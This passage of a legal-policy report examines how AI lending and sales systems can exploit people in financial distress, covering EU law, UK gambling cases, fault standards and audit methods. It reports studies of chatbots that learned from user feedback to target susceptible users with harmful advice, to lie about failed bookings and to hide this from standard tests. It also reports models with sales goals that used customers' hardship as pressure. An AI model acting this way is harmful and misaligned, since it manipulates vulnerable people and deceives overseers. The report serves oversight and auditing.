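An unlabelled pattern involves neither. The hypothetical lender's model predicts only who will accept a loan. Suppose people in distress accept the expensive loan 42% of the time and others 10%. Of the 192 visitors with all three signals, 62.5% are in distress, so their average acceptance rate is 0.625 × 42% + 0.375 × 10% = 30%. The model learns this rate from past visits, and the site shows these visitors the expensive loan because only 20% of them would accept the cheap one. Distress explains most of the difference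 in acceptance between these visitors and everyone else, but it appears nowhere in the lender's data, code or reports. A large model might still represent distress internally, but an investigator could find that only by examining the model's inner workings.

Chen and colleagues found that gambling advertisements on Facebook reached socioeconomically vulnerable groups more than others, which may be an example of this pattern. Their data don't show whether the advertisers chose these audiences or Facebook's software reached them because it selected people who were likely to respond.

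Language models can also adapt to a user's finances without saying so. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that models rarely mentioned a user's socio-economic status, but Llama tended to recommend "high-end options" to high-status users and "budget-friendly" ones to low-status users. The researchers' automatic check missed this because it searched the answers for certain keywords. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's wording changed models' answers about government benefits and salaries, although they didn't test signs of poverty. Recommending cheaper products to poorer people is usually helpful, but a chatbot trained to maximise loan sales could use the same cues to push expensive loans.

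A firm usually needs a label or score of financial distress to decide whom to offer a payment break, but it can pursue more sales without one. A ban on predicting distress would therefore stop the payment breaks while allowing the hypothetical lender to continue its existing practices.

### Where the Guidelines draw the line on proxies

Paragraph 110 of the European Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act gives the example of predatory advertising aimed at low-income postcodes. It adds that a system doesn't automatically exploit poor people if it disadvantages them by accident because of biased training data. It contrasts this with systems that target them deliberately, or that target proxies, such as postcodes, that "closely correlate" with the protected characteristics. A firm that knows about the bias and the likely harm but does nothing can still be exploiting people, so what the firm knew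 may matter too.

Paragraph 111 then excludes systems that use a wide range of general variables to target consumers, such as the brand and model of someone's phone, the size of their city, and how much and where they travel. The Commission accepts that such facts may reflect people's economic situation in general, but says they are "not determinative" of whether someone is in a specific vulnerable situation.

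Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable because almost all marketing data are related to income, and a company that advertises luxury watches to owners of expensive phones isn't exploiting anybody. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors that a person is in the top quarter of earners. But evidence that someone is probably not rich doesn't establish that they can't pay the rent.

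But the wording of the two paragraphs leaves a large gap, because a variable can correlate closely with distress without determining it. Postcodes are an example, since plenty of people in poor areas pay their bills on time. Paragraph 111 also describes the excluded variables as ones that "do not tangentially correlate" with vulnerable groups. Taken literally, that would exclude only variables with no connection to those groups. Phone models don't fit the description well, because default rates differed so much between Android and iOS users.

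The gap matters more when a lender combines signals. Suppose 25% of people in a low-income postcode are in distress, compared with 10% of all visitors. In the worked example, 25% of visitors with an old phone are also in distress, but the share rises to 62.5% among visitors with all three signals. An authority that checked the lender's inputs one at a time might clear the phone under paragraph 111, clear the time of the visit because it is an even weaker signal, and miss that the combination identifies people in distress much better than the postcode would.

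An authority could avoid this by applying the Commission's test to the audience that the system selects. The authority would ask how common distress is among people who see the expensive loan, and how much more likely people in distress are to see it than others. Paragraph 111 allows this reading, because it excludes only variables that don't correlate with vulnerable groups. The reason for that exclusion no longer applies when a model combines variables into a set that correlates closely with such a group.

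The lender would object that firms couldn't know in advance which combinations were permitted, and that a model with hundreds of inputs will always select audiences that differ in income. But correlation alone doesn't break the law. The ban also requires exploitation, material distortion and significant harm, so the watch company would still comply. The lender has a better argument about thresholds, because the Guidelines don't specify how close a correlation has to be. An audience with 62.5% of people in distress would probably count, but the wider audience, with 35%, is harder to judge.

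The reading about rent arrears may decide the lender's case, because it concerns a person's debts directly, unlike a phone model, and is unlike the Commission's examples of general variables. If the lender removed this input and kept the other two, the probability of distress for a visitor with both would fall to 40%, which is still four times the average and a better indicator than the postcode.

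### Inferred distress under the GDPR

EU data protection law applies to the lender's predictions whether or not they amount to exploitation. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers evaluating a person's economic situation, interests or behaviour. A distress score is therefore profiling, and so is a prediction that a visitor will accept a loan, because it evaluates their behaviour.

The GDPR doesn't prohibit profiling in general, but the lender needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. Article 21 also lets anyone object to profiling for direct marketing, and the firm must then stop. But few people object to a profile they don't know about, and a request for a copy of their data may not reveal it. A lender with a distress score would probably have to disclose the 62.5%. The hypothetical lender could disclose only a 30% chance of accepting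 a loan, which would mean little to the person who asked.

Article 9 forbids firms to process special categories of data, such as health data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A person's finances aren't a special category, so the ordinary rules apply when a lender infers that someone is about to miss the rent, but the stricter rules would apply if it inferred that they were ill.

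In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 on data that indirectly reveal a special category. A Lithuanian law required people connected with publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The case began when the authorities penalised someone for not filing a declaration, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Court held that publishing such details was "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person", as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. Publication therefore counted as processing special-category data, although a partner's name is ordinary information in itself.

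By this reasoning, the stricter rules apply to data that reveal a sensitive fact, even if a firm avoids the fact itself. Financial distress isn't on the list of sensitive traits, so the ruling helps only when the same data also reveal a trait that is. Suppose two visitors are equally far behind on their rent. One has been reading about arrears, and the other about arrears during chemotherapy. The second visitor's browsing record indirectly reveals something about their health, so the lender would need to satisfy Article 9 before using it, but the first visitor has no such protection.

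Zaman and Garimella, following the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that laws like the GDPR give people rights over the data that firms collect but almost none over what firms infer. The Lithuanian case shows that this claim is too broad for sensitive traits. It is more accurate for financial distress, where the law regulates the processing but does not treat the inference as sensitive.

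Lawmakers are revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and some early ideas would have affected inferences. A European Commission draft would have changed the treatment of sensitive data, but the Commission dropped that change from its final proposal in November 2025, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

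The member states' position would also add an article letting firms use personal data to develop and operate AI systems without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many firms already rely on this basis, but that its use for AI has been legally disputed. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, so the text may still change. If the article became law, the lender could more easily justify training its model on visitors' records, but it would still have to show that its interest in selling more loans outweighed the interests of the people whose distress the model had learned to detect.

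## Whether the firm must know or intend

Nobody at the hypothetical lender asked the model to find customers in distress, and the staff may not know that it does. How far that excuses the lender depends on the law's standard of fault, which is what a firm must have intended, known or overlooked to be held responsible.

### Four standards of fault

Most laws on exploitation use one of these standards, or a mixture of them:

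- Purpose: the firm set out to exploit people. The lender would be at fault if a manager had asked for a model that finds people who can't refuse a loan.
- Actual knowledge: the firm knew what was happening and carried on. The lender would be at fault if an analyst had reported that most people who saw the expensive loan were behind on their rent, and the managers had changed nothing.
- Foreseeability: a reasonable firm would have known, whether or not this one did. Lawyers also call this constructive knowledge.
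- Effect alone: the practice exploits people, whatever anyone knew. The lender would be at fault from the day its site began sorting visitors by distress.

An authority can prove an effect from records of offers and repayments, but to prove a purpose it usually needs something that staff said or wrote. None of the main laws requires purpose. The table below shows what fault, if any, each one requires, and whether the lender's website meets that standard when the pattern first appears and after several months of repayment records. It covers only fault, so the lender could still escape liability for other reasons.

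| Rule | Standard of fault | When the pattern appears | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Effect for the distortion, foreseeability for the harm | Arguable | Probably met |
| EU general clause | The care of an honest trader, which is close to foreseeability | Arguable | Probably met |
| EU rule on vulnerable groups, Article 5(3) | Foreseeability | Arguable | Probably met |
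| EU aggressive practices, Article 9(c) | Awareness of a grave misfortune, as one factor | Not met | Not met unless the customer mentions it |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 (proposed) | Actual knowledge | Not met | Probably not met |
| US unfairness and abusiveness | Effect | Met | Met |
| UK Consumer Duty | Foreseeability by a prudent firm | Arguable | Met |
| New York's pricing bill | Effect | Met | Met |

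### "The objective, or the effect"

The AI Act's ban covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so an intention to distort is enough but not necessary. In the European Commission's interpretation, the objective may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, and it can differ from the purpose for which the provider sells the system.

The Guidelines apply the same approach to behaviour that nobody planned. In paragraph 69, the European Commission includes systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the ban in point (a) of the Act on "purposefully manipulative" techniques sounds like it requires purpose. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation wins better ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The Commission treats deception the same way in paragraph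 73.

Paragraph 69 makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the firm has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission doesn't define "incidental". The lender could call its system's manipulation incidental, but training a system to maximise accepted loans will keep strengthening a pattern that increases them, so the pattern is hardly incidental.

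When an authority considers harm, paragraph 94 makes foreseeability an objective test based on technical and scientific knowledge, so the lender's sincere surprise would not count for much. Paragraph 95 suggests precautions such as clear information, user controls, and compliance with other laws and industry standards. Paragraph 96 makes an exception for outside events, such as a user becoming depressed because of something in their private life. This exception could excuse the lender if a borrower unexpectedly lost their job a week after taking a loan, but it would not if the borrower was already in arrears and the system had used their reading about arrears to choose the loan.

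The Guidelines give an example close to the lender's case. A wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and be seriously harmed, and took no steps to prevent it, the ban applies even though the provider meant well.

Paragraph 110, on firms that know about a harmful bias and don't correct it, requires actual knowledge. It also requires that the system "unlawfully" discriminates. In the next paragraph, the European Commission lists racial origin, ethnicity, nationality and religion as grounds of discrimination, so the lender could argue that steering people by poverty isn't unlawful discrimination.

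Paragraph 110 refers back to the passage on foreseeability, which suggests that a firm can also be liable for unplanned targeting that it should have known about. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the ban by never checking for such targeting. The lender's case also isn't really one of biased data, because its records accurately showed that night-time visitors accept expensive loans, and the system did what the lender had trained it to do.

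### Models that learned to target a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without anyone intending it to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

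Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. It encouraged drug use and violence in therapy-style conversations, told users that failed travel bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful actions users were considering, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users less likely to approve of bad advice. The few who would still approve when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

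Some invented figures show why training would find such a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Harmful encouragement gets a thumbs up from 90% of them and 10% of the others, while sensible advice gets one from 30% of them and 80% of the others. The chatbot then earns:

- 790 thumbs up by giving everyone sensible advice (6 + 784)
- 116 by encouraging everyone's harmful habits (18 + 98)
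- 802 by encouraging only the susceptible users (18 + 784)

Targeting adds only 12 approvals, but a procedure that keeps whatever raises the total will still tend towards targeting. The same applies to the lender's system, where the total is accepted loans rather than approvals.

The researchers tried two main fixes. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

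Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When Williams and colleagues had a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but an authority that searched it for evidence of a harmful purpose could easily find a stated intention to help the user instead.

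No real people took part, and the researchers designed the susceptible users themselves. But the targeting did not depend on hints about gullibility, and harmful behaviour also emerged in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that training can produce targeting nobody intended, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

### A sales target can be enough

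Many newer models exploit hardship with no extra training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models act as company chat assistants in 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model preferred when it had no sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. The basic instruction didn't mention the customer's weaknesses. Some customers wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and others wrote that money was not an issue.

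Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' anxiety or lack of money to support it. When an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, a model that had always recommended the refund now strongly suggested the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". The sales goal made the nine open models more likely to use a customer's finances as a reason to buy, and that increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't. The corresponding difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points.

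The airline in this example wanted to hand out vouchers, and nobody had asked the model to use the customer's poverty. The airline would probably be innocent under a purpose standard, but its position under a foreseeability standard is getting weaker as results like these become public. One of the 15 models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of its replies under any instruction, so a firm might have to explain why it chose a model that did so more often.

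Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages themselves and didn't measure whether anyone would have given in. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which human participants received advice from GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, although they still rated the advisers as helpful. A fivefold rise in the odds would raise a 20% chance to about 56%.

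A model that often uses manipulative tactics may still have little effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures both how often models use these tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on finance, health and public policy in the US, the UK and India. An authority would need similar evidence about a lender's chatbot, because pressure that changes nobody's decision doesn't materially distort behaviour.

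### Certainty about one person

The proposed Digital Fairness Act sets a much higher standard of fault than the AI Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 of the proposal, on harmful personalised prices, applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and the trader has no duty to find out.

Suppose the lender charged its night-time visitors more, so that Article 13 could apply. Even if it had calculated the 62.5% chance of distress for visitors with all three signals, that figure probably wouldn't amount to reasonable certainty. If an authority required 95%, the odds of distress would have to rise from 15:9 to 19:1, so the lender would need another signal at least 11.4 times as common among people in distress as among others.

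Yet the lender could know with near certainty that it was overcharging at least 100 people in distress, without being reasonably certain about any one of them. If each of the 192 visitors independently had a 62.5% chance of being in distress, the chance that fewer than 100 were would be well under 1%.

The standard works better in conversation. A customer who tells a chatbot that they have lost their job and face eviction has given the trader the certainty the standard requires. The standard also protects a small shop from liability when it cannot tell that a customer is in hardship. But it gives customers little protection against a firm that profits from estimating who is probably in hardship.

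### What a betting company should have known

English judges considered several of these standards in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, a dispute about a betting company's marketing to a gambling addict that the Court of Appeal decided in 2026. In the High Court in January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that the gambler's consent was ineffective, although she accepted that the gambler had deliberately ticked the boxes and may even have craved the marketing.

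The High Court's ruling didn't depend on what the company knew. The judge accepted that even with the best systems, a gambling firm would still face an "ineradicable" risk of relying on invalid consent. For a firm that relied on consent, the ruling came close to imposing liability based on effect alone.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision in April 2026, partly because no company could be sure of complying with such a rule. The company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise: a gambler's vulnerability would matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Lord Justice Warby rejected this too, because courts would have to examine the state of mind of both sides, and a company might have to prove that a customer was not impaired or that it could not have known. The GDPR requires reasonable efforts to verify parental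 consent for young children, which implies that firms have no similar duty to investigate everyone else.

What a company knew may still matter in other ways. Lord Justice Warby suggested that using personal data might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that a disability or external factor had overborne the customer's will or compromised their ability to choose. The company's barrister had accepted at trial that a gambling firm could not rely on its legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" of the problem. The High Court judge made no finding on whether the company had such grounds. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the appeal judges' remarks may have opened another line of argument against companies.

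The claim that the company used the gambler's data unfairly remains undecided. The gambler has also appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court gave permission in part on 28 September, according to the case summary for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). One of the questions raised is whether consent is purely objective, but the summary doesn't specify which questions the court agreed to hear.

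If courts accept the suggestion about fairness, the lender's months of repayment records could count as grounds to know. An eviction deadline might also be an external factor that compromises a borrower's ability to choose, though Lord Justice Warby was discussing gambling and did not mention debt.

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to prove that a company should have known. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, a landlord who had lost more than £1.4 million over ten years argued that the betting exchange Betfair should have stopped him. The case depended on whether Betfair knew or ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. His account had been in deficit since 2012, and in June 2018 an internal review concluded that he didn't seem able to fund his losses. But he then supplied more evidence of his property income and, when Betfair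 asked, said he was comfortable with his spending.

The trial judge found that Gibson had actively hidden his gambling problem, and that Betfair could hardly have spotted such a problem just by analysing a customer's data. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. The decision would help a lender whose borrowers lied about their finances. It helps the hypothetical lender much less, because Betfair had repeatedly asked Gibson how he was paying for his bets, and the lender asks its customers nothing. The law firm Bird & Bird advises gambling companies to keep clear records of their affordability enquiries so they can show what they knew.

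### Ignorance or profiling

Requiring actual knowledge gives the lender a reason not to check for targeting. Suppose that steering visitors earns it £100,000 a year, and that there is an 80% chance that a proper check would reveal the targeting and force it to stop. Checking would then reduce its expected annual profit from steering from £100,000 to £20,000. The lender would also have a reason to delete its repayment records, so that nobody could discover the pattern by accident.

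But as industry groups object, a duty to identify every vulnerable customer would mean profiling everyone for hardship. The lender would also make many mistakes, since most visitors with at least two signals in the earlier example were not in distress. The resulting file would be useful to the lender's marketing staff and to data brokers, who have sold similar lists of struggling families. Someone who wants to borrow £50 until Friday may also reasonably prefer that the lender not investigate the rest of their life.

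These two dangers conflict if the law requires knowledge about each person, but much less so if it requires knowledge about the system, because a lender can find out what its system does to groups of people without deciding who belongs to them.

### Checking the system without profiling customers

One way to do this is aggregate monitoring, in which a firm compares results across groups of customers. The lender could compare missed payments and renewals between people who saw the expensive loan and people who saw the cheap one. It already has these records, and it wouldn't have to label anyone as distressed. The UK's Consumer Duty requires something similar.

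A firm that monitors only its overall default rate could miss the harm. Suppose 5% of borrowers normally default, but the system pushes a vulnerable 2% into loans on which half of them default. The overall rate rises only to 5.9%, which a manager could easily mistake for normal monthly variation. Comparing default rates by which loan people were shown makes the harm easier to find. A gap may reflect differences in risk that existed before the loan, so it would be a reason to investigate but not proof of exploitation. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has happened, and misses borrowers who repay on time by skipping meals.

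The lender could also collect financial data only for testing. It might ask some customers to volunteer details of their income and debts, store the answers separately from its sales system, use them to check who sees which loan, and then delete them. It would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

People in the worst financial trouble may be the least willing to volunteer, and the lender would be tempted to reuse the answers for marketing. If an outside body held the data and gave the lender only group results, that would remove most of the temptation, but it would cost more.

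Whether such results have legal consequences depends on the standard of fault. Under the AI Act, they could make the harm foreseeable, and a firm that ignored them could hardly deny that it knew about the problem. Under Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal, they would probably have no effect, because they don't show that any particular consumer is vulnerable. Lawmakers could close this gap by also covering traders who know, or should know, that their pricing system is likely to harm vulnerable consumers as a group.

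A firm that checks its system also needs some assurance that it won't be worse off than one that doesn't. The Guidelines partly provide this, because the European Commission takes corrective measures into account. A lender that found the pattern in its third month and fixed it in the fourth would be in a much better position than one that never checked.

The lender could avoid much of the problem by showing every visitor both loans with their total costs, because it then wouldn't need to know who was in distress. A chatbot would need a different rule, which could be the definition Jiang and colleagues used in their experiment. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the company's option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Sympathy and explanations of cost didn't count. A lender could apply that rule to every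 conversation without keeping a record of anyone's hardship.

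## How to test a system for exploitation

If the lender keeps showing each visitor a single loan, somebody has to find out what its system does to people in distress. That might be a regulator, an outside researcher or the lender's own staff. The legal tests mostly come down to four questions that an auditor, meaning anyone who tests a system, can try to answer with data:

| Question | Legal element | Main method | Access needed | What it can't show |
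|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change with distress? | Selection of vulnerable people | Paired test accounts or invented customers | An ordinary customer's | Why it changes, or how many real people it affects |
| Is the change against the person's interest? | Exploitation or unfair advantage | Comparing the offer with a baseline | Prices, costs and offers to similar customers | What each person would have preferred |
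| Does it alter what they do? | Material distortion | Randomised trial with the personalisation switched off | Control of the live system, or the firm's past experiments | Whether the new decision was a bad one |
| Does harm follow? | Significant harm | Comparing outcomes in linked credit records | Customer records matched with a credit bureau's | Harm that never reaches a credit file |

The AI Act's ban applies only if the answer to every question is yes. EU consumer law requires no harm beyond a distorted decision, so an authority applying that law could leave out the credit records.

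### Testing with invented customers

In a paired test, an auditor sends a system two invented customers who differ only in their signs of financial distress, and compares what each gets. To test the hypothetical lender, the auditor could load the site in the same minute on two phones, one of them old, with a browsing history full of pages about rent arrears. The auditor would have to repeat this many times, because sites also vary their pages at random, as Instacart did in its price tests.

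Auditors can use this method without the firm's help. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most audits of real services are done from outside because of legal limits and a lack of cooperation from platforms. But invented customers may not resemble real ones, and the auditor can't see how many real people get the same treatment.

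The largest test of chatbot advertising by income so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie and three colleagues. They created 91 accounts to represent neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial groups, and collected 3,602 advertisements from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts representing lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to see an advertisement. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so a difference of $40,000 would multiply them by 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. If 3% of conversations from the poorer area carried an advertisement, about 1.4% of those from the richer area would.

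This is good evidence that the output varied with income, but weak evidence of exploitation. Most of the advertisements were for consumer goods, and seeing more of them isn't necessarily worse. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in what the accounts talked about. They also found that the advertisements were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, which fits OpenAI's claim in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising doesn't change the answers.

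A study of real users would also have had to account for subscription tier. The advertisements examined in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) run on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. People who pay for a more expensive tier are probably richer on average, so advertisements would reach poorer people more often even if OpenAI's system ignored income. An auditor can avoid this problem by putting every test account on the same tier.

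Results like these also go out of date quickly. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and now accepted some financial advertisements. An audit from the spring could have missed loan advertisements that first appeared in the autumn.

### Varying several signals at once

*From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used automated TikTok accounts and treated the price of the device as a proxy for income. An auditor testing the lender might find nothing by varying only the phone, because the lender's model uses a combination of signals. The auditor would also need to vary the time of the visit and the browsing history. With two values for each signal, there are 2³ = 8 kinds of visitor, and comparing all eight would show whether an old phone matters only after midnight.

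Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, used this design to test 13 AI models acting as personal shopping assistants. They invented 32 users, one for each combination of five traits, such as good or bad finances, a senior or junior job, and good or poor health. Every user made the same request, such as one that mentioned a meeting in Chicago, and every assistant chose from the same 200 flights. They then subtracted the average price recommended to users in financial trouble from the average recommended to wealthy users.

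Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap on flights was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 for GPT-5.5. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more on average and poorer users' cost $51 less. So the output changed with financial trouble, but mostly in a direction poorer users might welcome. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether anyone is worse off.

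An auditor should also express distress in several ways, because a result based on one phrase may reflect only that phrase. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well advertisements matched invented searches. It rated two loan advertisements more favourably when the search referred to a man than when it referred to a woman. Differences by age were much less stable and depended on which words the search used for old or young people.

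Many shopping chatbots don't let outsiders send messages automatically. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that the auditor must then either type every message by hand, which is slow, or build a copy of the chatbot, which may behave differently. Its test of Amazon's chatbot Rufus found that messages in minority dialects of English were more likely to get poor answers, and typing errors made this worse. Customers of the German furniture shop who mistyped their email address were unusually likely to default, so a sales chatbot that responds differently to typing errors could be treating people in financial distress differently, even when they never mention money.

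Pressure may build over several messages, so a single-message test would miss it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a language model to play people with mental health problems in ten-turn conversations. It ran each of 30 user profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 transcripts. An auditor of the lender's chatbot could replace the profiles with borrowers, some of whom mention a lost job or an eviction, and look for the turn at which the sales pitch changes.

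### Pairing advertisements

On a social network, the platform decides who sees an advertisement, often by predicting who will respond. An auditor can test this process by posing as an advertiser, buying two advertisements with the same budget and target audience, and running them at the same time. If the platform shows them to different groups, the cause is probably its delivery algorithm rather than who was online. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) calls this the paired-ads method and describes it as the best available.

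Earlier audits of advertising delivery found that job and housing advertisements reached genders and races unequally, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. One of these audits was a starting point for the US Department of Justice's lawsuit against Meta. A later study found that differences in qualifications, which Meta could have cited in its defence, didn't explain the skew in job advertisements. An auditor could apply a similar control to loans by advertising an expensive loan and a cheap one that offer the same amount equally quickly. If the expensive loan still reached more people in distress than the cheap one, a greater need for fast money couldn't be the reason.

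Platforms don't normally tell advertisers which viewers are behind on their rent, so an auditor would have to infer financial distress from something like a postcode. Errors in that inference make it harder to detect a real difference between distressed viewers and others.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually design a test so that it has at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size when there is. The second figure is the test's power. To compare two acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is then about

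*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose 6% of people in distress accept the expensive loan, compared with 4% of everyone else. The bracketed term is 0.0564 + 0.0384 = 0.0948, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The auditor therefore needs about 1,860 people in each group.

That assumes the auditor knows who is in distress. Suppose instead that the auditor sorts people by a proxy, which gives one group in which 62.5% are in distress and another in which 5% are. The expected acceptance rates are now

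- 0.625 × 6% + 0.375 × 4% = 5.25%
- 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.10%

The difference has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 1.15, so the auditor needs about 5,300 people in each group. If a weaker proxy produced groups with 35% and 5% in distress, the difference would be only 0.6 points and the auditor would need about 18,300 people in each group. A small audit that finds no difference is poor evidence that the lender treats everyone alike.

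A larger sample won't help if the proxy affects acceptance for reasons other than distress. People with old phones might accept the expensive loan more often because the cheap loan's application form doesn't work on their phones. The auditor would then find a difference that had nothing to do with distress, and testing more people would only make that difference look more certain.

Repeated visits from one account also provide less information than the same number of visits from different people, because the system may keep treating an account the same way. Suppose an auditor makes 93 visits from each of 20 accounts, a total of 1,860. If the correlation between results from the same account is 0.05, the visits provide as much information as 1,860 / (1 + 92 × 0.05), or about 330, independent ones. For the same reason, the amount of information in the ChatGPT study depends on its number of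 accounts, 91, as well as its 127,000 conversations.

### What the firm's own records can add

An investigator inside the firm, or an authority with the legal power to demand its records, can look for the cause of a difference. The system's objective is a good place to start. An objective that counts only accepted loans would be a reason to look further, though a sensible objective doesn't prove that the system is harmless.

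The next step is to list the model's inputs, also called features, and test what each one does. The investigator could take 10,000 stored visits, delete any record that the visitor read about rent arrears, and run the model again. If 400 visitors would now get the cheap loan instead of the expensive one, that input changed which loan those 400 were offered. This test is more precise than comparing two invented visitors, and it uses the lender's real customers.

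If removing one input changes hardly any offers, other inputs may carry the same information. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid users' employment details, GPT-5.5's gap on health insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, but hiding financial details reduced gaps on flights from $92–$198 to $17 or less. An investigator should therefore remove related inputs together as well as one at a time.

Giving a model more information can also hide the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had access to only a user's two emails about money, the gap on flights was $175, but with the whole inbox it was $91. The model still nearly always opened those two emails first, and the researchers suspect that the rest of the inbox diluted their effect. A test that gives each invented customer a long and varied history might therefore underestimate the effect on someone who talks only about their debts.

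A lender's internal experiments with different versions of its page may be the most useful records. The investigator should ask to see the versions the lender rejected, and ask what it measured and why it chose the version it did. If the lender rejected a page showing both loans because it reduced profit, even though it also reduced renewals and missed payments, the experiment is evidence of how the page affected customers and of what the lender knew. If the lender measured only sales, its experiments provide little information about harm.

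### Reading a model's internal activations

An investigator can use a probe to examine a large language model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving a message and producing an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the user is poor. Investigators can use this method because the model has too many internal steps to check each one, and its reply may not mention distress.

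Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. They first had language models write 3,000 conversations with imaginary users of lower, middle or upper socioeconomic status. To the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, beginning "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. Each recording was a list of 5,120 numbers, *x*. The probe learned a weight for each number and calculated

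*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂₀*x*₅₁₂₀)

where σ is a function that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. On 600 conversations kept out of training, the best probes for socioeconomic status were right 97% of the time.

Real customers' status would probably be harder to detect, because the writers of these conversations were told to make each user's status show. To study the lender's chatbot, an investigator would also have to train a new probe for financial distress itself, using conversations with people who were behind on their bills and people who weren't.

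A probe can be very accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. A message about an eviction will leave some trace in the activations, whether or not that trace affects the reply. The probe may also combine clues that the model never combines. Researchers use simple probes partly to limit this risk. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose in the model's later layers, which suggests that their probes weren't only picking up individual words.

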